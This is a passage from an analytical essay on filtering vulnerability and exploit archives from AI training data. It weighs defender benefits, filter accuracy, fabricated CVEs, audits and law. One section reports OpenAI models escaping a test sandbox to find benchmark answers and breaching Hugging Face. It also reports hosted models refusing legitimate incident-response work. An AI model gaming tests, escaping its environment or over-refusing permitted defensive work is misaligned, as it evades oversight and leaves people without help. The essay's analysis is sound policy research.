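The team trained on versions of these documents that another Qwen model had rewritten as paraphrases, textbook chapters, questions with answers, and explanations of severity scores. The rewriting expanded 65 million tokens to about 936 million. After mid-training, the team fine-tuned the models on a mixture of security conversations and general instructions, then adjusted their general style of answering in a last stage.

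Averaged over 13 tests, the smaller model's score rose from 48.6% to 61.7%, a gain of 13.1 points. The larger model's rose from 54.6% to 63.2%, or 8.6 points. The smaller model's results varied a lot by task:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MiST-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the attack techniques in a description | 9.4% | 57.3% | 47.9 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 58.2% | 79.3% | 21.1 |
| Mapping a CVE record to its weakness class | 53.5% | 73.9% | 20.4 |
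| Choosing ways to reduce a risk | 5.5% | 25.7% | 20.2 |
| Telling flawed code from its patched version | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 |
| General computer-security questions | 78.0% | 83.4% | 5.4 |
| Judging statements about CVE records | 84.5% | 87.3% | 2.8 |

Scores improved on every test, and Ovadia and colleagues describe the gains as broad. But one test, naming attack techniques, accounts for 28% of the total gain, and without it the average gain is about 10 points. That test requires the model to give each technique's code from MITRE's catalogue. A model that understood an attack but didn't know the codes would fail it, and a defender could look the codes up.

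The code test is the closest to a reviewer's daily work, and the scores are very low. The model is given a flawed function and its patched version and has to classify both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a model that tends to give both functions the same answer can score below that. MiST-8B has far more knowledge of vulnerabilities than Qwen3-8B, but it still can't reliably detect one in code.

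### Did the models see the answers?

Security tests are often built from the same public records as the training data, so a model may remember the answers. To guard against this, Ovadia and colleagues removed the CVE records that two of the tests' question sets used, along with code whose fixes appeared in the code test, before generating any text. They also kept multiple-choice questions out of the generated text so that the models couldn't learn the format.

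Finally, they compared all the training text with the tests and deleted any sample that shared 13 consecutive words with one. These controls removed about 3.8% of the mid-training and fine-tuning samples. A paraphrase of a test question could still get through, which matters when the training data consists largely of paraphrases. The controls also can't remove anything Qwen had already memorised. The team recommends private tests and tests on newer material.

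When mapping flaws to weakness classes, NIST and VulnCheck agreed only 59.5% of the time, while MiST-8B matched the test's reference answers 73.9% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, but they suggest that a model trained on NVD records may partly be learning how NIST's analysts label flaws. That is still useful, especially now that NIST leaves most new records without its own analysis.

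### Which part of the training helped

To see what mid-training contributed, the team skipped it and ran only the fine-tuning. The smaller model averaged 57.6%, compared with 62.4% after both stages. (The final stage lowered the 62.4% to 61.7%.) Mid-training therefore accounted for 4.8 points, about a third of the gain before the final stage. The fine-tuning data included conversations generated from the same sources, so some of the remaining gain may also come from those sources. Some may come from the general instructions, which made up more than three-quarters of the fine-tuning text.

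The team also removed one style of rewriting at a time, which lowered scores by between 1.4 and 2.8 points. It did not remove one source at a time, so the results don't show what would have happened if it had removed the CVE records but kept the weakness catalogue, the detection rules and the guidance.

The team trained another model on 2.4 billion tokens of unrewritten security text, more than twice as much as MiST's mid-training data. That model did worse than MiST on nearly all the tests. Explanations seem to teach a small model more than raw documents do. If that also holds in pretraining, losing bare CVE records might hurt defenders less than losing the textbooks and blog posts that explain them.

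Two projects from 2025 used mostly unrewritten text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco made by training Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. The model's score for weakness mapping rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, about level with a Llama model almost nine times its size. Its score on threat-intelligence questions rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. But its score didn't change on one broader security test, and it fell by 1.2 points on another and by 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge.

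The security company Trend Micro published its training data as well as its models. In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report that further training raised a Llama model's combined security score by 15.88%. The 559,054 vulnerability entries in their hand-picked collection supply about half its text, but they make up less than 4% of the full dataset, which includes far more security text from the general web.

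A result in Cisco's report casts some doubt on how much the half a million vulnerability entries helped. Kassianik and colleagues tested Primus-Seed-8B on weakness mapping, the task that seems to need the entries most. The model, apparently trained on just the hand-picked collection, scored 62.2% and ordinary Llama scored 63.0%, a difference well within the noise. Perhaps the entries didn't include the weakness class, or Llama had already learned what it could from such records.

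### Finding the flaw in the code

Knowing about flaws is of limited use to a programmer who has to find one in a large project. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), also at Cisco, trained small models for this task. Each model gets a general description of a type of weakness and a copy of a real project known to contain such a flaw. It can run 15 commands to search and read files, without network access, and then has to name the files that contain the flaw.

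The score, called F1, combines the share of named files that are right with the share of flawed files that the model found. If Larkspur's flaw is in one file and the model names that file and one other, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

On 500 tasks, the Antares model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.223. OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5 scored 0.229, and GLM-5.2, the best of the other open-weight models tested, scored 0.186. The best conventional scanner scored 0.086. Even the best models missed most of the flawed files. Antares scored 0.828 on tiny projects but did poorly on large ones and on flaws spread over several files.

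IBM's Granite models, from which Cisco built Antares, had scored almost zero, largely because they couldn't work in a terminal at all. Security text made up 71.5% of the first round of Antares's training, but Antares also learned from recordings of code searches and from practice with rewards for finding the right files. The main results don't separate the effect of the security text from that of the other training, so they don't show how much of the score depends on that text.

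GPT-5.5 did about as well without Cisco's training. A filter may therefore hurt performance on this task less for large models than for small ones, although GPT-5.5's pretraining data presumably included many vulnerability records.

### Adding text and removing it

These experiments show that training small models on more security text, suitably prepared, improves their scores on security tests. It doesn't follow that filtering out such text would lower scores by the same amount, because the models had already been trained on a good deal of it before the experiments began.

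On weakness mapping, Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% and MiST-8B scored 73.9%. Filtering would produce a model like Qwen3-8B but with no CVE records in its training data, and nobody has measured what such a model would score. Filtering would lower the score by 8.5 points if that model scored 45%, or by 33.5 points if it scored 20%. MiST-8B's 20.4-point gain over Qwen3-8B is consistent with either loss.

A model probably learns more from the first few thousand records than from the next hundred thousand, so removing everything could hurt more than adding extra records helps. But filtering might do less harm than that, because a model can also learn what "missing authorization" means from textbooks and ordinary programming advice, which a narrow filter would leave in.

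It is also unclear how many records ordinary models were trained on. Kassianik and colleagues found that the English-language filter behind FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, would discard CVE descriptions because their abbreviations and fragments make them look unlike English. Developers who use such collections may have been accidentally excluding some records for years.

Most of the tests are also limited because they ask for facts in multiple-choice form. Ovadia and colleagues say they did not comprehensively test incident triage, log analysis or help with secure coding. A model could lose ten points on a multiple-choice test and still write a good patch, or keep its score and miss an attack in a log.

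The same objections apply to evidence about attackers. Chen, Li and colleagues made a small model better at writing exploits by adding archive data, but their study also can't show how much worse a model would be without ever having had that data. Advocates of filtering can't fairly count the study as evidence of a large benefit while rejecting MiST as evidence of a loss to defenders.

### What a fair test would compare

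A fair test would compare three otherwise identical models: one trained with the archives, one without them, and one with the records but no exploit code. Researchers would replace the removed text with other text so that all three trained for equally long. This would extend the two-model experiment, with and without the archives, that could separate memory from skill in exploitation.

The models would then do defensive work as well as exploitation tasks. Researchers could measure how many new flaws each model found in code review, whether its detection rules flagged attacks without flagging normal traffic, and whether its patches stopped a working exploit.

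If the model without archives caught 10% fewer flaws in review and completed 10% fewer exploits, the equal drops wouldn't make the filter neutral. A hospital that misses one more flaw may suffer more than a gang that has to try one more target, and there are many more defenders than attackers. But the test would at least show whether the filter reduces defensive or offensive performance more, which none of the published experiments does. Small models would be cheap enough to train for this test, though their results might not hold for large ones.

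### Looking it up instead

For a flaw in a named product, a search is usually more useful to a defender than what a model remembers from training, because it also finds the current severity score and any reports of attacks. SecGemini, a Google model with live access to threat intelligence, had the highest scores in Kassianik and colleagues' comparison. It scored 86.1% on weakness mapping, against 72.0% for Foundation-Sec-8B. SecGemini is also a stronger kind of model that reasons before it answers, so search may explain only part of the difference.

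Some defenders can't send anything to an outside service. A power company, for example, may keep its control systems on a network with no internet connection. Ovadia and colleagues and the Antares team both cite such users as a reason to build small models. These defenders can't look up Larkspur on a search engine, and their small models will have memorised fewer records than a large one.

It can keep its own copy of the records, however. MiST's CVE records average 152 tokens, so the whole list would come to roughly:

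400,000 × 152 ≈ 61 million tokens

That is a few hundred megabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick. Someone has to carry updates across regularly, but the office has to do that for software fixes anyway. If small models can use a security record in the prompt as well as EleutherAI's filtered models used biology passages, the need to work offline is a weaker objection to filtering than it first appears. No study has tested this with security records.

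A local copy doesn't solve the code reviewer's problem. Antares had no network either, but in the test it was given the kind of weakness to look for, a hint reviewers often lack. One remedy is to have the model check the code for each class of weakness in turn, which Cisco's software for Antares can do automatically. This takes many more runs, but Antares finished all 500 test tasks in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141.

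Attackers can use the same substitutes. A gang could run Antares on open-source code to find flaws to exploit. Cisco kept the best version for itself and released the two smaller ones with rules against offensive use, but such rules don't stop criminals.

Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to keep up with flaws in every program their organisation uses. A filter therefore seems unlikely to hurt attackers more than defenders when flaws are already known. For unreported flaws, a filter would hurt both sides if it made a model worse at recognising mistakes in code.

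Specialists on either side could also train a filtered model on the missing text. All of MiST-8B's training took about 57 GPU-hours, not counting data preparation. A security company or a well-organised gang can manage that easily. A school with one overworked administrator can't, though it could use a model that a security company had already trained. Filtering would make these specialist models more important to defenders, but it might also make them harder to build, because companies build them from general open-weight models. A Qwen model produced MiST's rewritten text, and an OpenAI open-weight model wrote the security reasoning used to train Antares.

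### When the model refuses

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions by sending the material to leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

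The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. With its help they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

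Hugging Face published that later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), after OpenAI had admitted that the attack came from its own models. Several of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment while trying to solve ExploitGym, and had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. According to Forlini, they reached the internet through a zero-day in a program called Artifactory. They could not have learned about that flaw from an archive, but they may have learned from archives how to find and exploit similar ones.

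Nothing suggests that Opus and Fable lacked the knowledge to read the log. The harm came from refusals, which developers can fix without retraining. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says Opus 5's safeguards trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. On one software test, the rate fell from 42% to 5%. He also blames Hugging Face for not joining Anthropic's vetting programme. Joining in advance is reasonable advice for next time, but a company that applied during an attack could wait two days for an answer even if Anthropic met its current response target.

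Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready to run locally before an attack. Boudier (2026) urges every company's security team to do so in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide published on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but its experience supports the advice. It also said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The episode supports opponents of filtering only indirectly. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which didn't need to recall the commands or exploit code because they were in the log. It did need to recognise what they were for and tell real damage from decoys. Filtering the archives from its training data might have weakened that ability and made the model less useful, but nobody has tested this.

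The complaints that Antipov collected from security workers in July were also about refusals and inconsistent blocks. Harm from missing knowledge would be harder to document. Hugging Face could see that a model had refused and try another, but an administrator whose filtered model misclassifies an attack on Larkspur as normal traffic gets an ordinary-looking answer and has no reason to ask again. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have also been public for only about a month, so people have had little time to notice such mistakes, let alone trace them to the filter.

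## Whether a filter would catch the material, and who could check it

The case for filtering depends on a developer being able to find and remove the archives' contents, which are scattered among hundreds of millions of web pages. Many of those pages mention security flaws for harmless reasons. A developer that removed the contents would also have to convince other people that it had done so, and they usually can't see its training data.

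### Sites, keywords and classifiers

A developer would probably filter in three steps, starting with the one that takes the least compute. It would first list the sites it doesn't want and drop every page from them. This removes cve.org and Exploit-DB but misses copies on university servers. It also works poorly on GitHub, where exploits sit beside ordinary code that developers want.

The next step is to search the remaining text for telltale words. CVE numbers are especially useful because they have the same format in every language. A Portuguese news story about Larkspur would contain the same number as the official record. The release notes of any product that includes Larkspur would also contain it, though they may mention only that the new version fixes the flaw. The search would miss an exploit that someone posted before the flaw had a number, or a lecture that explains the flaw without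 giving the number.

Other keywords take more work to choose. For its biology filter, EleutherAI had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject, and kept the 6,178 terms that were distinctive enough. Documents with at least two of these terms went on to the filter's last step.

The last step uses a classifier, which learns from labelled examples how to score documents. EleutherAI's labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge also appears online in lectures, articles and exam questions. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the examples. A classifier trained only on Exploit-DB entries would likewise be poor at recognising the same material in other forms. Building and running EleutherAI's most elaborate filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the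 model, so the extra computing isn't much of an objection.

Code is harder to sort than prose. Larkspur's patch looks like thousands of other routine changes and may contain no word that a filter could search for, even though it reveals where the flaw was.

Test code causes the opposite problem. After fixing the flaw, a careful programmer writes an automated test that requests another user's file and checks that Larkspur denies access. The test sends the same request as the exploit, so a classifier could easily confuse the two. Removing the test would take an example of good practice out of the training data, but keeping it would leave the substance of the attack in.

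### Measuring a filter's mistakes

Recall is the share of the unwanted material that a filter finds. Precision is the share of what it removes that really was unwanted. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 pages of exploits, and a filter removes 1,200 pages, of which 900 are exploits:

recall = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90

precision = 900 / 1,200 = 0.75

A developer can usually raise a filter's recall by lowering its precision, or the reverse. EleutherAI chose high recall for its keyword list, which found 98% of the unwanted documents in a test. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% when the test also included ordinary web pages. Yet removing everything the list flagged hardly hurt the model's general abilities.

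*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result with a keyword filter for text about AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the resulting models did about as well as others on general tests. Even so, the paper calls this kind of filter "likely unsuitable for production training runs". Both experiments suggest that developers can remove a good deal of harmless web text without much damage to a model, but neither tested removing ordinary code that resembles exploits.

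Published figures for recall and precision can also mislead. *CyberSecurity-100B*, the corpus of security text, includes a Chinese part that the team selected with its own classifier. The table shows the classifier's results on the team's test at three thresholds and the number of web documents it then selected.

| Threshold | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | Web documents selected |
|---|---|---|---|
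| 0.93 | 100% | 91.1% | 1,668 |
| 0.78 | 99.8% | 97.2% | 21,202 |
| 0.50 | 94.8% | 99.3% | 123,487 |

The excellent test results can't all hold for the web documents. If the strictest setting found 91.1% of the security documents, there were only about 1,830 of them (1,668 / 0.911). The loosest setting selected 123,487 documents, so at most 1.5% of its selections could have been right. If instead 94.8% of those selections were right, the strictest setting found only about 1.4% of the security documents.

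The likely explanation is that the test was too easy. The team trained the classifier to distinguish pages from 22 security sources from random web pages, and probably tested it on the same mixture. Real web text has many pages that fall between these two groups. A developer's claim of 95% recall for a vulnerability filter would mean very little without a description of the test.

### What 95% recall would leave behind

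The English part of *CyberSecurity-100B* holds a little over 4.4 billion tokens, despite the dataset's name. Suppose a developer wants to remove this much security text from a corpus that also has a trillion tokens of ordinary code. Its filter has 95% recall and wrongly removes 1% of the code:

security text missed: 4.4 billion × 0.05 = 220 million tokens

security text removed: 4.4 billion × 0.95 = 4.18 billion tokens

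ordinary code removed: 1 trillion × 0.01 = 10 billion tokens

precision = 4.18 / (4.18 + 10) ≈ 0.29

The filter keeps 99% of ordinary code, but most of what it removes is still ordinary code, because the data contains so much more of it than vulnerability material.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes a security corpus that includes 194,134 NVD records, which come to 60 million tokens. The 220 million tokens that remain are more than three times that amount. They probably include few NVD records, since the records look so alike that a filter should catch nearly all of them. A filter would be more likely to miss an unusual lecture or a long account of how someone broke into a system. The articles on offensive techniques in the *RedSage* corpus average about 9,500 tokens each, against 310 for an NVD record, and they probably teach a model more.

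The filter would tend to wrongly remove security tests and code that handles logins, permissions and memory. A model needs those examples to write safe programs, so losing 10 billion tokens of code this way could matter even if losing them at random would not. Nobody has measured what losing 1% of these examples would do.

None of these figures measures how much hacking ability the model would keep. They also depend on what counts as security text. Suryanto and colleagues ran a classifier over FineWeb, a larger collection of web pages, and it selected 89.8 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the total and twenty times the amount of English text in *CyberSecurity-100B*. Some of the difference comes from the size of the collection and from duplicates that the *RedSage* team later removed, but some probably comes from a broader definition of security text. A filter with 95% recall would miss about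 4.5 billion of those tokens, slightly more than all the English text in *CyberSecurity-100B*.

### Empty repositories and invented flaws

Even specialists have trouble deciding what is an exploit. VulnCheck's researchers used to accept about 51% of the GitHub repositories they reviewed for the company's exploit archive, but Peterson reports that this fell to about 45% in 2026. The most common reason for rejecting a repository is that it contains no exploit. Such repositories include empty placeholders, AI-written summaries, and ones with scripts that check for a flaw without exploiting it. The next most common reason is AI-written code that looks like an exploit but doesn't work.

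A filter that removed every repository presenting itself as an exploit would also remove many that aren't exploits, including empty placeholders, fakes, and scripts that check for flaws. Removing the placeholders and fakes would lower the filter's measured precision without harming the model, but losing the scripts would hurt defenders.

The records have similar problems. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, most of them about SQLite, a database program built into a great many other products. Several had CVE numbers and high severity scores, and Red Hat briefly gave one the maximum of 10. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabricated, apparently by a language model.

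Berger, who works for the security company JFrog, examined six of them in detail. One described mistakes on lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file. Others named functions that did not exist in the supposedly affected version. When Berger compiled the real program and ran the supposed attacks, none caused a crash.

The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, says that only some of the 54 invented flaws had been published on cve.org, and that MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. News reports gave the impression that all 54 had entered the official database. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), for example, said that they had "reached the US government's official database".

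That was quick, but it came after the records were published. Coopersmith explains that MITRE and most other numbering authorities rely on an "honor system" when they assign numbers for other people's software, because they often lack the money or equipment to check each report. A poster on the SQLite user forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts records without any validation but requires validation before removing them. Any site that copied the records that week may still have them, and a crawler could collect them from there.

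These fakes are a reason to filter that is unrelated to misuse. A model gains nothing from learning about a flaw in a function that doesn't exist, and Berger warns that an AI agent might try to repair one. People who disagree about exploits could agree to remove such records. A fabricated advisory reads much like a real one, so a classifier that relies only on wording would probably miss many. A developer could instead drop records that MITRE has since rejected, or check records against the software maker's own list of flaws.

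Filtering for quality can also work against filtering for safety. By the usual standards of data quality, a working exploit with a clear explanation is better than a broken one. For their security models, Ovadia and colleagues used a language model to sort 7,916 blog posts and kept 2,995, selecting for concrete, actionable accounts of threats and attackers' behaviour and dropping posts that offered only general or purely defensive commentary. A filter against misuse might well have done the reverse.

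### What developers disclose

Developers say little about whether they filter security text. Anthropic doesn't list the subjects it filtered out for Opus 5, and the "cyber-related" data that Moonshot removed could be anything from exploit code to every page about passwords.

Other developers describe filters with different aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. These aims are fairly typical. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of published filters, notes that such filters most often target hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual content.

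The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists data filtering among the ways to limit what a model can do, but warns that researchers are still studying how well such methods work.

### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to asking for a filter. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code assess whether their models pose serious risks to society, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and reduce them if not.

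ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the law firm BCLP both list filtering and cleaning training data among the measures that may be appropriate for reducing these risks. That wording does not oblige a developer to remove vulnerability archives. A company that hosts its model could argue that its vetting and blocking make filtering unnecessary.

The chapter's opening principles could support either side. Under one, signatories should take precautions where the science is too weak to fully assess a risk, which favours a broad filter. Under another, they are encouraged to use methods precise enough to reduce a danger without losing related benefits, such as limiting biological risks while preserving useful medical abilities. That favours a narrow filter that leaves advisories alone.

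Signatories must describe their risks and safeguards in a report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. They must also update the report as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The office could therefore learn about a filter that the public doesn't know about, but it may not have the staff to test it. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, yet they still thought the office was understaffed and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

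The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary might reveal that a developer crawled an exploit archive, but a list of sources can't show how many copies of the material a filter missed elsewhere.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less specific about data. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to filter vulnerability archives or disclose what a filter removed. The laws could still matter if a developer described a filter in its framework, because the public could then ask whether the developer had used it as described.

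### What archive owners can refuse

An archive's owner can turn crawlers away from its own pages with robots.txt or a login, without waiting for developers to act. A login also has some legal weight in Europe, because the copyright chapter of the European Commission's Code commits signatories to collect only content they can lawfully access.

A licence could forbid training on the material, but it would probably achieve less. The owner of an exploit archive often didn't write the exploits, and can't impose terms on copies that the authors have posted elsewhere. A vulnerability record is mostly facts, and copyright doesn't stop someone else from writing that Larkspur versions before 4.2 lack a permission check. The CVE Program lets anyone reuse its list and has no wish to forbid training on it.

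*CyberSecurity-100B* is restricted to academic use, and its terms also forbid commercial use. These controls have limited effect because each page in it keeps its original licence and any developer can crawl the same pages again.

An archive that refused all training crawlers would keep its contents out of both open-weight models and models built for vetted security teams. To supply only the models for security teams, it would need separate agreements with those models' developers.

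### Checking a filter from outside

A filter is easiest to check when its developer publishes the training data, as EleutherAI did, because anyone can then search the data for Larkspur's record. Publishing the removed documents too would show whether the filter took out harmless text, but for exploits it would also release a ready-made collection of attack code. The classifier is sensitive too, because someone could use it to collect exploits instead of removing them. *RedSage* and *CyberSecurity-100B* used similar classifiers to collect security text.

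A confidential audit would avoid this problem. An auditor could plant known copies of exploits in the data and count how many the filter removed, or read a random sample of what it kept. If about 0.5% of web pages concern security, as in the *RedSage* results, and a filter misses 5% of them, about one in 4,000 of the pages it keeps is a security page. An auditor reading a random sample would have to read about 40,000 pages to find ten. A language model could do most of the reading, though its mistakes would then affect the audit's results.

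The auditor would also need to know that the data they were shown were the data that trained the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to prove this. Each time training changes the model's weights, the software writes an entry with fingerprints of the weights before and after the change and of the text that produced it. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter it later without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the changes to check that the recorded text has the recorded effect. An outsider can use the finished certificate to ask whether a particular passage was in the training data.

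In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method detected almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough text to poison a model. It slowed training by at most 19%. But the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger than those tested, and a developer that added only a few records would be more likely to escape detection.

The method is also more limited where a vulnerability filter would need it most. Liu and Sharma say it can expose a developer's false claim to have withheld a passage if the developer makes both the model and the training data public. Their guarantee is narrower when the weights are public but the data are private, which is how companies usually release open-weight models.

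Even a perfect certificate can show only that the exact wording of Larkspur's record was absent from the training run it covers. It would not rule out a paraphrase, which has a different fingerprint. A certificate for the run that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro also would not show what K3 had already learned.

Other methods would let a developer keep its data private. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on either, which could in principle be a count of the documents that mention a CVE number. However, proofs of this kind are very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second for each training step on a model with only 10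 million parameters.

A dishonest developer could also prepare for the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that must prove its model is accurate on an auditor's test cases. The company trains the model to do well on those cases, passes with a valid proof, and keeps wrongly denying other people's claims. Similarly, a developer that knew which thousand exploits an auditor would look for could delete those and keep the rest. To prevent this, the auditor would have to choose the exploits in secret, after the developer had committed to its data.

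If a developer allowed no audit, outsiders could only test the finished model. If the model can recite Larkspur's record, the filter evidently missed it or a copy. But failure to recite the record wouldn't confirm that the filter worked, because the model may have been trained on it without memorising it, or may have learned to refuse.

### The censorship objection

A filter that can remove exploits can also remove political history. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue in *Position* that tools for making AI safe are just as useful to governments or companies that want to control what people know. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their data and building lists of sensitive keywords. The second step of a vulnerability filter is essentially the same process with a different list.

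Filtering may be a better tool for a censor than refusals are. A user can see that a model has refused, and may find a prompt that gets round the refusal. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that such prompts are a form of "freedom insurance", like the software people use to evade internet censorship. But no prompt can bring out what a model never learned, and its users may not realise that anything is missing. The difficulty of recovering filtered material also makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, so the censorship objection becomes stronger as filters improve.

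One reply is that censors already have filtering tools. Developers routinely filter for duplicates, quality and sexual content, so leaving exploits in the data would not make it harder for a government to remove something else. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that only organisations with a lot of money and expertise can filter data and retrain a large model, and that a government can ban the models it dislikes. They also don't want safety research to stop. A vulnerability filter would leave the originals online, unlike most censorship.

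This is a good defence of a narrow filter whose purpose is public, but a weaker defence of a secret filter for anything "cyber-related". Security text includes reports on government spyware and on states that hack journalists, which some governments would like to see removed. *Position* recommends opening companies' methods and data to independent auditors, and keeping enough competing models available that users can switch. A developer could partly follow the first recommendation by publishing its filter's definitions, its error rates and harmless examples of what it removes, without releasing any exploits. Outsiders could then object if the developer widened its definition of an exploit to include the spyware reports.
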